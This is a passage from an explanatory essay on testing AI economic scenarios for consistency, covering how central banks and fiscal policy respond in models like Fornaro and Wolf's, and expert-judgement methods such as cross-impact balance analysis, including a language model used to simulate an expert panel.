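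The Bank also described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, but no customer has yet paid for any AI. The national accounts still balance because the chips are real output, but a scenario's author or a lender could mistake the sales for proof of demand for AI.

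Higher interest rates would make all this harder to finance. If the $777 billion of equipment lasted four years, as Dean assumes for chips, it would have to earn about $245 billion a year after running costs to give investors a 10 percent return, and $484 billion a year to give them 50 percent. An economy on the verge of explosive growth might well produce that much. But if lenders expected such growth before AI companies had the revenue, the resulting rise in rates could prevent the construction of the data centres that the growth depended on.

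## How central banks and governments respond within a scenario

Interest rates depend on the central bank as well as on lenders, so a scenario that runs for several years needs to specify what the central bank does. If AI raises unemployment, the economy may slump if the bank leaves its rate alone, or boom if the bank cuts it far enough. Governments can also change the outcome through taxes and benefits.

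Authors can treat policy in three ways:

- They can freeze it, which shows what the technology would do if nobody reacted. But they have to specify what stays frozen. If the central bank keeps its rate at 4 percent while inflation drops from 3 to 1 percent, the real interest rate rises from 1 to 3 percent. Likewise, under unchanged laws, spending on unemployment benefits still rises when people lose their jobs.
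- They can make policy follow a stated rule, such as a formula that links the interest rate to inflation and output.
- They can let people with their own aims choose it, including central bankers who disagree and legislators who want to be re-elected.

Some models contain a policy response that is easy to miss. The Anthropic Institute's model has no central bank, but it assumes that demand never falls short, which has the same effect as including a central bank that always manages to sustain demand.

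### The same shock under different policies

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) shows how much the choice matters. In its model, firms use capital for a share J of all tasks and workers for the rest, and progress in AI raises J. Under the model's assumptions, J is also capital's share of income. Workers are 90 percent of households and spend everything they earn. The other 10 percent are capitalists, who own all the capital and value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger fraction of their income as they get richer. Nominal wages adjust slowly, which allows unemployment.

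Total output equals workers' spending, capitalists' consumption and investment. Workers spend (1 − J) × output, so

output = (capitalists' consumption + investment) ÷ J

Suppose output is 100 and J is 0.40. Workers spend 60, and capitalists consume 10.7 and invest 29.3. Then AI raises J to 0.43, and the central bank keeps the real return on wealth at its old level of 5.5 percent. If output stayed at 100, workers would earn and spend only 57. Capitalists would earn 3 more but consume only about 0.1 more, and weak sales would give them no reason to invest the rest. Firms could not sell everything, so they would cut production and wages would fall further. The decline stops when capitalists' income is back at 40:

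new output ÷ old output = old J ÷ new J = 0.40 ÷ 0.43 = 0.93

The formula does not include the productivity of the new machines, so with the real interest rate held fixed, output falls by 7 percent whether AI is slightly or vastly better than the workers it replaces. Better machines only reduce the number of people needed to produce the 93 units.

Fornaro and Wolf's equations and parameter values imply the following long-run results. In the last column, the central bank tries to restore full employment but cannot cut its rate any further.

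| | Before AI | Real rate frozen | Full employment | Rate at its floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 | 102 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 | 58 |
| Capitalists' income | 40 | 40 | 47 | 44 |
| Employment | 100 | 87 | 100 | 94 |

The boom under full employment takes time. In the first year, output rises by only about 0.3 percent because firms have not yet built the extra machines, and workers' income falls by about 2 percent. Workers come out ahead only after the capital stock has grown, eventually by about 23 percent.

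Fornaro and Wolf chose the productivity of machines to produce the 10 percent gain in output, so the gain is an input to the model. They call their calibration "highly speculative". The frozen column is also extreme, because no central bank would do nothing while employment fell by 13 percent. But it is a useful warning to anyone who leaves monetary policy out of a scenario. In the Citrini scenario, capital's share rises from 44 to 54 percent if capital receives all the income that labour does not. The same formula would then give a 19 percent fall in output, far worse than the recession in the memo.

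Fornaro and Wolf also describe a "paradox of productivity", in which firms automate to increase their sales but demand weakens so much that their sales fall. This is possible in the model, but it does not happen with their own numbers. Firms that newly automate a task sell about 21 percent more of it, even with the real rate held fixed. Other firms' sales fall by 7 or 8 percent.

### Why automation can raise prices at first

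Cheaper production should lower prices, and over time it does in this model. But when the central bank keeps everyone employed, prices rise first. The reason follows from the definition of the labour share:

price level = (nominal wage × workers) ÷ (labour share × output)

Fornaro and Wolf assume that half of the automation happens in the first year, so the labour share falls from 60 to 58.5 percent, a relative drop of 2.5 percent. Output per worker rises by only 0.3 percent. If nominal wages stay the same, prices have to rise by about 2.2 percent.

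Firms want fewer workers at the old level of pay. They will keep everyone only if real wages fall. Employers rarely cut nominal pay, so real wages fall through higher prices. Later, as firms add machines, productivity rises by more than the labour share has fallen, and inflation drops slightly below the target.

Under the same equations, employment would fall by about 4 percent in the first year if the central bank refused to accept any inflation. The same scenario therefore starts quite differently depending on whether the central bank reacts to events by aiming for full employment or for stable prices.

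Brault and colleagues find a similar conflict in a model where AI enters only one of two industries. Lower interest rates raise spending everywhere, so a cut large enough to re-employ office workers could also push up prices in construction. Restoring full employment takes a rate cut of 3.34 percentage points if AI automates tasks, but 1.48 points if AI instead makes workers more productive and has the same effect on output. Brault and colleagues add that supporting jobs at existing wages may delay changes the economy eventually needs to make.

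Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, also doubts that prices will fall, but for different reasons. AI lowers inflation in the short run only if it raises productivity by more than it raises the real cost of inputs. Productivity can fall at first, while firms retrain staff and reorganise their work, but expectations of future profits increase spending right away. In the third quarter of 2025, capital spending by five of the largest AI infrastructure companies was more than 65 percent higher than a year earlier, compared with 9 percent for the rest of the S&P 500.

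These two explanations imply different policies. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, prices rise while firms want fewer workers, so higher interest rates would reduce employment. In an investment boom, spending is too high and higher rates are the usual remedy. An author who writes that AI raises inflation therefore has to specify the cause before deciding how the central bank responds.

The United States in late 2026 looked more like an investment boom, with plentiful job openings, although an energy shock was also raising prices. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that many Federal Reserve officials blamed data-centre construction for faster inflation, and that many signalled support for further rate increases. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, had earlier argued that AI could let the economy grow without worsening inflation, which would leave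 room for lower rates.

Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes three paths that Warsh outlined in a speech on 16 November. In one, growth rises and the country stays close to full employment. In another, growth is also high, but displaced workers push up unemployment. In the last, investors are disappointed, share prices fall and the economy slows. Committee members who agreed on which path the economy was on could still disagree about interest rates, since some may mind inflation more than others. A scenario that refers only to "the Fed's response" leaves out this possible disagreement.

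### When the rule uses the wrong number

A policy rule removes the need to guess what officials will want, but it still requires estimates. Lenzu uses a standard one, often called a Taylor rule:

policy rate = natural rate + inflation + a × (inflation − target) + b × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, the natural rate is 1 percent, and inflation is at its 2 percent target. The rule sets the policy rate at 3 percent when the output gap is zero. If output falls 4 percent below its sustainable level, the rule lowers the rate to 1 percent.

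AI changes the natural interest rate, which nobody can observe directly. If it falls from 1 percent to zero and officials still assume 1 percent, they will set their policy rate one percentage point too high, tightening policy without intending to. Lenzu finds that AI could move the natural rate either way, because faster expected growth raises it while greater inequality and fear of job loss lower it.

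Timing may help to reconcile these effects. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (2026) suggests in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* that investment in data centres may have raised the natural rate for now. The rate could fall later, once the productivity gains have arrived or if well-off consumers receive a larger share of income. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, the real rate needed for full employment also rises at first, from 5.5 percent, then falls to about 4.7 percent. A scenario with a single interest rate for the whole transition would leave out this reversal.

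Officials also have to estimate how much the economy can produce. In the late 1990s, information technology was raising American productivity growth, but officials could not tell from the available data whether the economy was expanding its capacity or overheating. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, resisted calls to raise rates sharply. Lenzu judges that he was right, since unemployment fell without sustained inflation. But judging inflation correctly did not prevent technology shares from crashing in 2000.

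Cook argues that higher unemployment in a productivity boom may arise because workers need new skills or a different occupation, rather than because spending is too low. Lower interest rates would then raise prices without helping those workers much. A rule that treats all unemployment as a sign of weak spending would set rates too low.

### The floor under interest rates

The zero lower bound, the limit on how far a central bank can cut its interest rate, can turn an AI boom into a partial slump even if the bank does everything it can.

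Fornaro and Wolf assume that people accept a lower return on bonds than on capital because bonds are easier to sell. In their model, the real bond rate starts at 0.5 percent and cannot fall below zero. At first, firms invest heavily and the limit does not matter. Once most of the machines are in place, investment slows, and workers' smaller share of income holds back consumption. Full employment would then require a real bond rate of about −0.4 percent. Since the rate stops at zero, output ends up only 2 percent above its starting level instead of 10 percent. Low sales also discourage investment, so the economy loses some productive capacity as well as jobs.

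This result depends heavily on where the floor is. Fornaro and Wolf set it at zero in real terms, but central banks set nominal rates. With inflation at 2 percent, a nominal rate of zero is a real rate of −2 percent, which is low enough to restore full employment in their example. In the same equations, the economy would reach a floor of −2 percent only if capital's share of income rose by about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for a floor of zero.

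That is the size of the shift in the Citrini scenario, so the model gives some support to CitriniResearch's claim that cutting rates to zero would not be enough. CitriniResearch instead argues that rate cuts cannot stop an AI agent from doing a product manager's work for $200 a month. That is true, but rate cuts can raise spending enough for another employer to hire the product manager. The zero lower bound supports the memo's conclusion better than this argument does.

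The United States also had considerable room to cut interest rates at the end of 2026. A ten-year yield of 5.08 percent suggests that investors did not expect short-term rates to return to zero soon. A scenario that starts in 2027 and relies on the zero lower bound must first include a long series of cuts.

### Paying employers to keep workers

Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or, equivalently, cuts in taxes on labour. The government pays part of every employer's wage bill and taxes capitalists to fund this. Workers then receive a larger share of income and spend it, while lower labour costs hold prices down. An interest-rate cut also raises spending but pushes prices up.

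A subsidy of 5 percent of wages would raise the workers' share from 57 back to 60 percent of output, at a cost of 3 percent of output. In the simplest version of the model, where investment is fixed, this would raise output from 93 to just over 100 with no change in the real interest rate. The economy could produce about 100.6, so the subsidy would end nearly all the unemployment. A subsidy of about 2.2 percent would cancel the first year's inflation in the full-employment case.

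A subsidy's effect on investment depends on the state of the economy. In a slump, higher spending makes new machines more profitable. At full employment, workers' extra consumption competes with investment, and the central bank has to raise interest rates. A subsidy that helps during a slump could therefore slow growth if the government introduced it during a boom.

The subsidy would be harder to carry out in practice than it is in the model, where it is too small to affect which tasks firms automate and capitalists cannot avoid the tax by moving money or changing their behaviour. Still, 3 percent of output is well within what governments have spent in past crises. Scenario writers who describe a long slump after an automation shock of this size have to explain why the government doesn't spend that much.

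### Taxes on wages and profits

Governments have to fund their response, and automation shrinks one of their main sources of revenue. Most federal revenue comes from taxes on people's incomes and payrolls. In the Citrini scenario, federal receipts in early 2028 are 12 percent below the official projection, just as more people need help. CitriniResearch attributes the shortfall to lower payroll and income tax receipts from workers. It says that the gains went to capital but leaves out taxes on capital.

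Suppose, for illustration, that the government taxes wages at 25 percent and profits at 15 percent, and that 10 percent of output moves from wages to profits.

| | Change in revenue, percent of output |
|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | −2.5 |
| Taxes on profits | +1.5 |
| Total | −1.0 |

Federal receipts are roughly 17 percent of output, so the loss is about 6 percent of receipts. Counting only the wage taxes would put the loss at 15 percent.

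Taxes on profits may arrive late, though. American companies can deduct the full cost of much new equipment as soon as they buy it, so a company that spends its profits on chips may owe little tax for years. Shareholders pay no tax on a rising share price until they sell. In the Citrini scenario, share prices fall by 38 percent, which would eliminate much of the revenue from capital gains. A 12 percent shortfall is believable after a crash, but the crash would cause much of it.

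Falling revenue and rising need are a problem for the government in the Citrini memo's scenario, but not the trap the memo presents, because the government can borrow. A shortfall of 12 percent of receipts is about 2 percent of output. Paying $30,000 a year to each of the roughly 10 million additional unemployed people would cost $300 billion, or about 1 percent of output. CitriniResearch itself notes that the government ran deficits of 15 percent of output during the pandemic. In a slump caused by too much saving, government borrowing also puts the owners' idle savings to use. Borrowing would be more expensive in a fast-growth scenario, where companies compete for the same savings and interest rates are high.

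Borrowing is less suitable if the displaced workers never recover their incomes. Someone then has to pay for permanent support, most obviously the people who gain from AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. As AI improves, wages fall for people whose work it can replace, rise with total output for people such as nurses and managers, and rise faster than output for the engineers and researchers who build AI. Some of the lost tax base therefore reappears as high salaries rather than profits.

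Jackson and Kanik then ask whether a tax on the profits of a single AI supplier could compensate the workers who lose. When AI first becomes good enough to replace them, it is only slightly cheaper than they are, and the supplier's profit grows more slowly than their losses, so the government also has to tax the people who build AI. Once AI is much more productive, the profit tax alone is enough.

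The required tax rate also depends on the goal. To keep displaced workers at their old level of consumption, the rate must first rise and then fall, because the economy eventually grows so much that a small fraction of the winners' income is enough. To give every worker an equal share of the gains, the rate must keep rising. An author who writes that AI taxes pay for a basic income should state which goal it is meant to achieve.

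Their model leaves out unemployment, and its taxes on wages don't discourage anyone from working, so compensation would be harder to finance in practice. But the result about timing is a problem for the "Transition Economy Act" proposed in the Citrini scenario, which would support displaced workers partly through a tax on AI computing. Such a tax might raise little at first. If AI agents became extremely cheap, it could also raise little later, because most of the gain would go to the firms that use AI and to their customers. A general tax on profits would capture more of that gain.

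### Whether legislatures act in time

Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026) predicts that democracies facing mass displacement would change their tax, spending and regulatory policies enough to offset the worst outcomes, but gives no evidence for this. In CitriniResearch's scenario, policy does not offset them, at least until mid-2028. Politicians recognise the problem early but argue about redistribution, competition with China and the deficit while the economy gets worse, and CitriniResearch mainly blames this delay.

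The fastest American precedent is the government's response to the pandemic. On 27 March 2020, two weeks after declaring a national emergency, the president signed a law that sent $1,200 to most adults and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Household income after tax rose that year despite enormous job losses. But the extra $600 expired at the end of July, and Congress did not agree on another large package until late December.

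Policymakers could act quickly in 2020 because everyone could see the cause, nobody blamed the people who lost their jobs, and most politicians expected the emergency to be temporary. CitriniResearch fairly points out that the last condition would not hold for workers replaced by AI. Automation would also be harder to recognise as the cause, especially if office workers lived on their savings for several months, as they do in the memo.

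The financial crisis is a closer match. A recession began in December 2007, and Congress approved tax rebates two months later. It did not pass a large stimulus until February 2009, five months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Unemployment still reached 10 percent that October. In the Citrini scenario, no major law has passed by the end of the memo, seven months after the November 2027 crash, and unemployment is at 10.2 percent. That response is slightly slower than the one in 2009.

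Congress did little for factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that government transfers replaced only a small part of the income lost in the affected areas. Those losses were spread over many years and concentrated in particular towns, so they never became a national emergency. Congress could respond just as weakly if automation displaces workers slowly. But office workers are more numerous and live in every state, so politicians would find them harder to ignore.

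Voters can also act without waiting for Congress. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026).

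The votes support part of Citadel's argument, since they show that democracies can push back against AI before it has caused mass unemployment. If enough places refused data centres, computing would become more expensive and firms would replace fewer workers. But developers can build elsewhere, and blocking a data centre doesn't help anyone who has already lost a job. Blocking it also removes construction work and investment, which would worsen a slump. The votes are evidence that people react quickly to costs they can see on a utility bill, but not that legislatures would quickly agree on how to share AI's profits.

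Citadel's prediction and CitriniResearch's scenario conflict less than they seem, because they cover different periods. Citadel describes what it would take for demand to stay depressed, and a government that did nothing for a decade would be surprising. CitriniResearch's scenario requires Congress to fail for only about a year and a half, which the experience of 2008 makes plausible. It is less plausible that every policy response would fail at once, because spending on unemployment benefits rises without a new law and the Federal Reserve can cut rates at an emergency meeting, as it did twice in March 2020. The memo also ends about four months before a presidential election. Extending the slump through 2029 would require explaining why the winners, elected with unemployment above 10 percent, did no better.

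## Checking consistency through expert judgement

A scenario may include events that no economic model can predict, such as Congress acting, voters accepting data centres, or two countries racing to build the most powerful AI. These events still have to be consistent with the rest of the scenario. When no model covers the whole scenario, foresight practitioners, who build scenarios for governments and companies, usually ask experts how each part would affect the others. The experts may discuss this in a workshop, or they may score each effect so that a computer can search for combinations of outcomes that support one another.

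### Cross-impact balance

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed a scoring method called cross-impact balance in 2001. According to ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page from the method's home institute, such methods suit topics that people understand only qualitatively but that are too complex to work through in one's head. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out the procedure:

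1. Choose the descriptors, which are the factors that matter to the scenario, and list a few possible states for each. AI investment, for example, might be high or low.
2. Score how strongly each state of one descriptor promotes or hinders each state of every other. The scale usually runs from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no direct influence.
3. Pick one state for each descriptor. This combination is a candidate scenario.
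4. For each descriptor, add up the scores that each of its possible states receives from the chosen states of the other descriptors.
5. Keep the scenario only if every chosen state scores at least as high as its rivals.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every possible combination.

Weimer-Jehle's example has five acquaintances who each agree, disagree or are indifferent on a public question. The scores describe who influences whom. Of the 243 possible combinations of opinions, only two pass the consistency check. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree and the other three disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. The method can therefore reveal indirect effects that an author who thinks about one pair at a time would miss.

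A combination that passes resembles an equilibrium because each state is the best supported one given all the others, so nothing pushes any of them to change. The Canadian research centre Cascade Institute's introduction, *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, uses the term "inter-systemic equilibrium". But unlike general equilibrium, cross-impact balance has no budgets or quantities that have to match. A scenario would pass if the experts' scores supported it, even if households, firms, the government and foreigners all spent more on American output while that output fell.

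### A four-descriptor example

Suppose a scenario has four descriptors with two states each: automation (fast or slow), household spending (strong or weak), AI investment (high or low) and policy support for households (large or small). This gives 16 combinations. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Influence of | On fast automation | On strong spending | On high AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
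| Fast automation | – | −2 | +2 |
| Strong household spending | −1 | – | +3 |
| High AI investment | +2 | +1 | – |
| Large policy support | 0 | +2 | 0 |

To keep the table short, we assume that opposite states have opposite effects. Strong spending adds 3 to high investment, so weak spending subtracts 3 from it, and every effect on high investment is reversed for low investment. The −1 in the first column reflects the idea that weak sales push firms to cut costs by automating. Nothing in the example influences policy support, so both of its states always pass.

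Now take a combination like the Citrini scenario, with fast automation, weak spending, high AI investment and small policy support.

| Chosen state | Scores it receives | Total | Rival state's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast automation | +2 from high investment, +1 from weak spending | +3 | −3 |
| Weak spending | +2 from fast automation, −1 from high investment, +2 from small support | +3 | −3 |
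| High AI investment | +2 from fast automation, −3 from weak spending | −1 | +1 |

The combination fails because low investment has more support than high investment. But if weak spending subtracts only 1 from high investment, high investment scores +1 and the combination passes. If it subtracts 2, the two states tie and the combination still passes.

With the original scores, two of the 16 combinations pass. One is a boom with fast automation, strong spending, high investment and large policy support, and the other is stagnation, with the opposite of all four. If we reduce the 3 to a 1, four combinations pass, including the Citrini-like one.

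The verdict on that combination therefore depends on a single judgement about whether AI investment needs healthy consumer spending. Albrecht, who thinks it does, would presumably choose about −3, and CitriniResearch, in whose scenario firms buy AI to cut payroll even when sales are flat, about −1. Both could be right over different periods. The arithmetic shows where they disagree but doesn't settle the question. Anyone who publishes such a verdict should also publish the scores that would reverse it and the evidence for those scores.

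A combination that fails can also suggest which descriptor would change first. In a step called succession, the analyst switches each failing descriptor to its best-supported state and recalculates. In the example, investment drops to low. Automation then receives −2 from low investment and +1 from weak spending, so it slows, and the economy ends up in stagnation. The steps have no dates, and when several descriptors fail at once, the path can depend on which one the analyst changes first, so this sequence is not a forecast of an investment bust.

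### What 1,800 judgements can support

Real applications have far more scores. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes the world in 2040 with 11 descriptors, including the economy, inequality, energy and information technology, and its matrix has more than 1,800 scores. Of about 4.05 million combinations, 11 pass the consistency check. Nine of these are similar futures of poverty, inequality and authoritarian politics, one is a general collapse, and one is a great improvement on the present.

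Homer-Dixon and colleagues chose this method partly because general equilibrium models, among others, need "unrealistically precise estimates" of a vast number of parameters. The scarce evidence on AI's elasticities shows that this complaint is fair. But simple scores can measure different things. Weimer-Jehle uses a 3 for a strong influence, whereas the Polycrisis Core Model uses it for high confidence that the influence exists. A tiny effect that nobody doubts would get a low score under the first definition and a high one under the second, so adding up levels of confidence doesn't show which influence is stronger.

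Homer-Dixon and colleagues also expect the errors in their scores to be mostly unbiased and so to cancel out. This would be more convincing if the scores came from many independent people, but one team produced all of them, and a shared outlook could bias hundreds of scores in the same direction. The team acknowledges that its members' values affect their judgements and plans to release the matrix so that others can enter their own scores.

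The published results show how narrowly each scenario passes, measured by the smallest gap between a chosen state's score and its best rival's. For the three largest scenarios of decline, this gap is zero, so at least one chosen state in each only ties with a rival. Two of the three differ only in how much the climate warms, so changing a climate score might eliminate one but leave the other. The general finding of decline is therefore more robust than the exact count of 11.

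A stable state might be very hard to reach from the present one, so stability alone doesn't make these the world's "most probable futures", which is what Homer-Dixon and colleagues call them. They also report that more than three million inconsistent combinations lead to the scenarios of decline, compared with about ten thousand for the hopeful one, but most of those combinations may have no realistic chance of occurring.

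### Story and simulation

Environmental researchers often combine expert judgement with a numerical model in an approach called story-and-simulation. A group writes storylines about the future, and modellers translate them into inputs and run the model. The group then revises the storylines in light of the results, the modellers adjust the inputs, and the cycle repeats. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large international study of the world's ecosystems, built its scenarios partly in this way.

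Modelling a story can expose contradictions in it, but only in the parts that the model covers. *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios* (Kosow, 2015) explains that this limits the check, as does the writers' frequent failure to state their own assumptions. Kosow also cites Schweizer and Kriegler's reconstruction of the storylines behind the IPCC's 2000 emissions scenarios. It found that the storylines varied widely in internal consistency and that the IPCC's set left out several fully consistent scenarios.

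The approach can also remove part of a story for a bad reason. Revising the Citrini scenario to match the Anthropic Institute's model would mean removing the recession, because that model assumes that demand never falls short. The story would then agree with the model, but the author would have learned nothing about whether the recession was possible.

Kosow studied two projects that used cross-impact balance, instead of the writers' intuition, to build the qualitative scenarios. One prepared data about Germany in 2030 for the federal environment agency's models. The other linked scenarios for water management in Lima in 2040 to a simulator of the city's water system. Kosow conducted 32 interviews, compared successive versions of the scenarios, and gave marks from 1 (very low, or not at all) to 6 (very high, or fully). "Traceability" here means a reader can follow the authors' assumptions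 and how they reached their results.

| | Germany 2030 | Lima 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability of assumptions about future developments | 5 | 5 |
| Traceability of assumed links between them, for outsiders or non-experts | 2 | 2 |
| The same, for method experts inside the project | 6 | 6 |
| Internal consistency of each scenario | 6 | 5 |
| Consistency between the story and the numbers | Does not apply | 4 |
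| Consistency between the experts' matrix and the numerical model | Not compared | 2 |

The high marks for internal consistency mean little, because Kosow judged consistency by the rule of cross-impact balance, and the software selects only scenarios that satisfy that rule. Lima's 5 comes from one scenario out of four, in which the project gave up the matrix's structure to keep the scenario group's support.

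The bottom row matters more. In Lima, the stories and the numbers looked similar but rested on different assumptions about what causes what. An AI scenario could have the same problem. A story in which layoffs cause a slump and a model in which workers search slowly for new jobs could both produce 12 percent unemployment. Comparing the figures would not reveal that lower interest rates might solve the first problem but not the second.

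The evidence comes from two projects, and Kosow alone assigned the marks. Kosow works at the institute where Weimer-Jehle's method originated, which if anything makes the low marks more believable. Although the method requires the experts to write down every judgement, outsiders could hardly follow why they thought one development would lead to another.

### A language model as the panel

Convening experts to agree on hundreds of scores takes months. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* describes a faster alternative, in which a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, simulated all the experts for a study of Germany's energy transition up to 2050. Five simulated specialists, in fields from regulation to consumer behaviour, debated until they agreed on 15 descriptors with three states each, which gives about 14 million combinations and 1,890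 scores. Another ten simulated people, representing groups such as trade unions and investors, then chose one pathway, and three simulated modellers turned it into numbers.

The simulated panel also rated its confidence in each score. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations in which scores varied at random around the agreed values, with more variation where confidence was low. In the four-descriptor example, suppose the −3 from weak spending to high investment had the lowest confidence rating, which in the study corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5. If only that score varied, with normally distributed errors, the Citrini-like combination would pass in about 25 percent of draws. With the highest confidence rating, it would almost never pass. These pass rates are more informative than a single verdict of "inconsistent", but they are not probabilities of a slump.

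One model plays all five experts, so their opinions draw on the same training data and are not independent, even when they are instructed to argue. Their confidence ratings come from the same model as their scores, so an error that the model makes confidently would remain in all 10,000 runs. Comparing these scores with a human panel's scores on the same descriptors would show how serious this weakness is.

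The simulated modellers also did not have to respect accounting identities. For example, energy use by sector did not have to add up to total energy use. The researchers suggest that analysts could enforce such identities afterwards. In an economic scenario, the same omission could let wages and profits add up to more than total income. Checking this takes minutes and requires no expertise, so analysts should do it whether the experts are human or simulated.

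### Three exercises on AI

Expert exercises about AI have mostly relied on discussion instead of scores. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the University of Virginia held in December 2025. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios in *The future of AI*. The research group Convergence Analysis and the forecasting platform Metaculus organised Threshold 2030, a two-day conference in Boston in October 2024.

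| | IMF and University of Virginia | CFG | Threshold 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45 to 50 people, about 30 of them IMF staff | CFG's own team, with 20 expert reviewers | 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters |
| Scenarios | Slow and fast adoption of the same powerful AI | Five, each with two endings | Three levels of AI capability in 2030 |
| Method | Discussion in six groups | Elimination of combinations, then drafting and review | Written stories, diagrams of causes, forecasts |

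#### How the economy entered

The IMF workshop considered economic feedback most directly. Participants expected automation to expand supply while job losses weakened consumption and higher returns on capital raised investment. Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that the effect on prices is uncertain, which is probably as much as a discussion without magnitudes can establish. Even rough estimates would have let participants judge whether investment would probably grow enough to offset the lost consumption.

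The groups also covered different subjects, such as government finances, trade and financial stability, and presented their conclusions to one another in plenary sessions. The published method includes no calculation to check that the groups assumed the same wages or growth.

CFG's method could not reject a scenario for being economically inconsistent. CFG started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research and whether one developer is at least a year ahead. None of the nine is about prices, wages or incomes. CFG left out job losses because they are "downstream" of what AI can do, and a global economic crisis because it is "upstream", an outside shock that makes it harder to fund AI. But in the Citrini scenario, AI causes job losses, which cause a crisis. If that crisis then cut funding for AI, the same chain of events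 would be both downstream and upstream, so a method that sorts factors this way can't test the feedback loop.

The finished stories do include economic adjustments. In one, strong demand for AI pushes up the price of chips, and cloud companies respond by designing their own. In the "Silicon blackmail" ending, American growth is one percentage point higher by 2028, unemployment rises slightly, and some central banks raise interest rates to cool technology and services. These events could occur together if displaced workers lacked the skills that growing firms needed. But higher rates would probably put other people out of work too, and the story doesn't cover this.

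At Threshold 2030, five groups drew cause-and-effect diagrams for productivity, the spread of AI, inequality, developing countries and quality of life. The diagrams were separate, so a change in wages in one did not have to match the wages in another. The participants also wrote stories and made forecasts. In stories about AI that outperforms people at all mental work, projected unemployment reached 40 percent. In their forecasts for 2030, the same group expected only a small rise in global unemployment and a stable labour share. The stories assumed very powerful AI and the forecasts did not, so the two sets of answers don't conflict. But anyone who combined the stable labour share with 40 percent unemployment would be describing an economy that the exercise had not examined.

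#### How policy entered

In the IMF workshop's first session, "Status Quo", participants assumed no policy changes, and in the second, "Governments Respond", they added the policy responses they thought likely. Comparing the two lets readers see which outcomes depend on policy. However, the slow-adoption scenario already contains new restrictions on AI and strong job protection, so "no policy changes" can refer only to policies such as taxes, public spending and interest rates. In the second session, participants doubted that taxes on capital would replace all the lost revenue from wages, but the published summary has no estimate of the gap.

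CFG included policy responses in the stories. In "The agent economy", another of the endings, governments start to test job guarantees and taxes on AI agents to fund retraining. The story gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell whether these programmes would support a few thousand workers or most of those who need it. Threshold 2030 participants expected governments to introduce a universal basic income in the most extreme scenario, and the organisers concluded that research on concrete economic policies was badly lacking.

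#### What the organisers checked

Only CFG systematically eliminated combinations of answers. Its nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations, and its team discarded many by judging pairs and triplets of answers. For example, the team rejected an arms race between America and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as urgent enough to start one. This is a political judgement, not a logical contradiction, so someone who disagreed could put the combination back.

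CFG also discarded some combinations that it considered plausible. It left out powerful, freely downloadable AI without large-scale misuse because it thought the cases with misuse were more useful to policymakers. A combination's absence from the set is therefore not evidence that it is inconsistent. CFG also made a mistake in checking one combination. Its list of factors defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but its explanation for rejecting the combination describes the lead as at least one year. Such mistakes are easy to make by hand and hard to notice in prose, which is a practical reason to put the judgements in a matrix.

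The expert reviewers mainly checked plausibility and looked for gaps. CFG mentions specialists in AI forecasting, Chinese AI governance, American national security and biological risks, but none in macroeconomics. The only quantities it projected were the computing power used for the largest training runs and how far AI automates AI research.

Agreement between such exercises is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share people and sources. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed CFG's scenarios, and CFG used *AI 2027* to help set upper limits on computing power. Two other reviewers, Duncan Cass-Beggs and Justin Bullock, spoke at the IMF workshop.

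### Do these checks discard surprises?

A boom can last for years even though its parts do not support one another. American house prices rose until 2006 while lenders made more and more loans that borrowers could not repay. A cross-impact analysis with accurate scores would probably have rejected that combination, but it happened and did enormous damage when it collapsed. Kosow reports a similar criticism from researchers who study large social and technological transitions. They argue that inconsistencies are signs of change, so a method that removes them may remove the most important futures.

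This objection is serious for AI scenarios because an economy could easily pass through the Citrini-like combination above for a year or two before investment collapsed.

*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) measures inconsistency instead of discarding inconsistent scenarios. In the Citrini-like combination, high investment scores −1 and low investment +1, so the chosen state, high investment, trails by 2. Ross tracks this gap along a scenario's path to show when the scenario becomes inconsistent and which descriptor is responsible. Analysts can then apply a shock in one period, or repeat the analysis with a different set of scores that represents, say, a more hostile world. They can also draw the scores at random and look for outcomes that are rare under the experts' central judgement but common enough under other scores to deserve attention.

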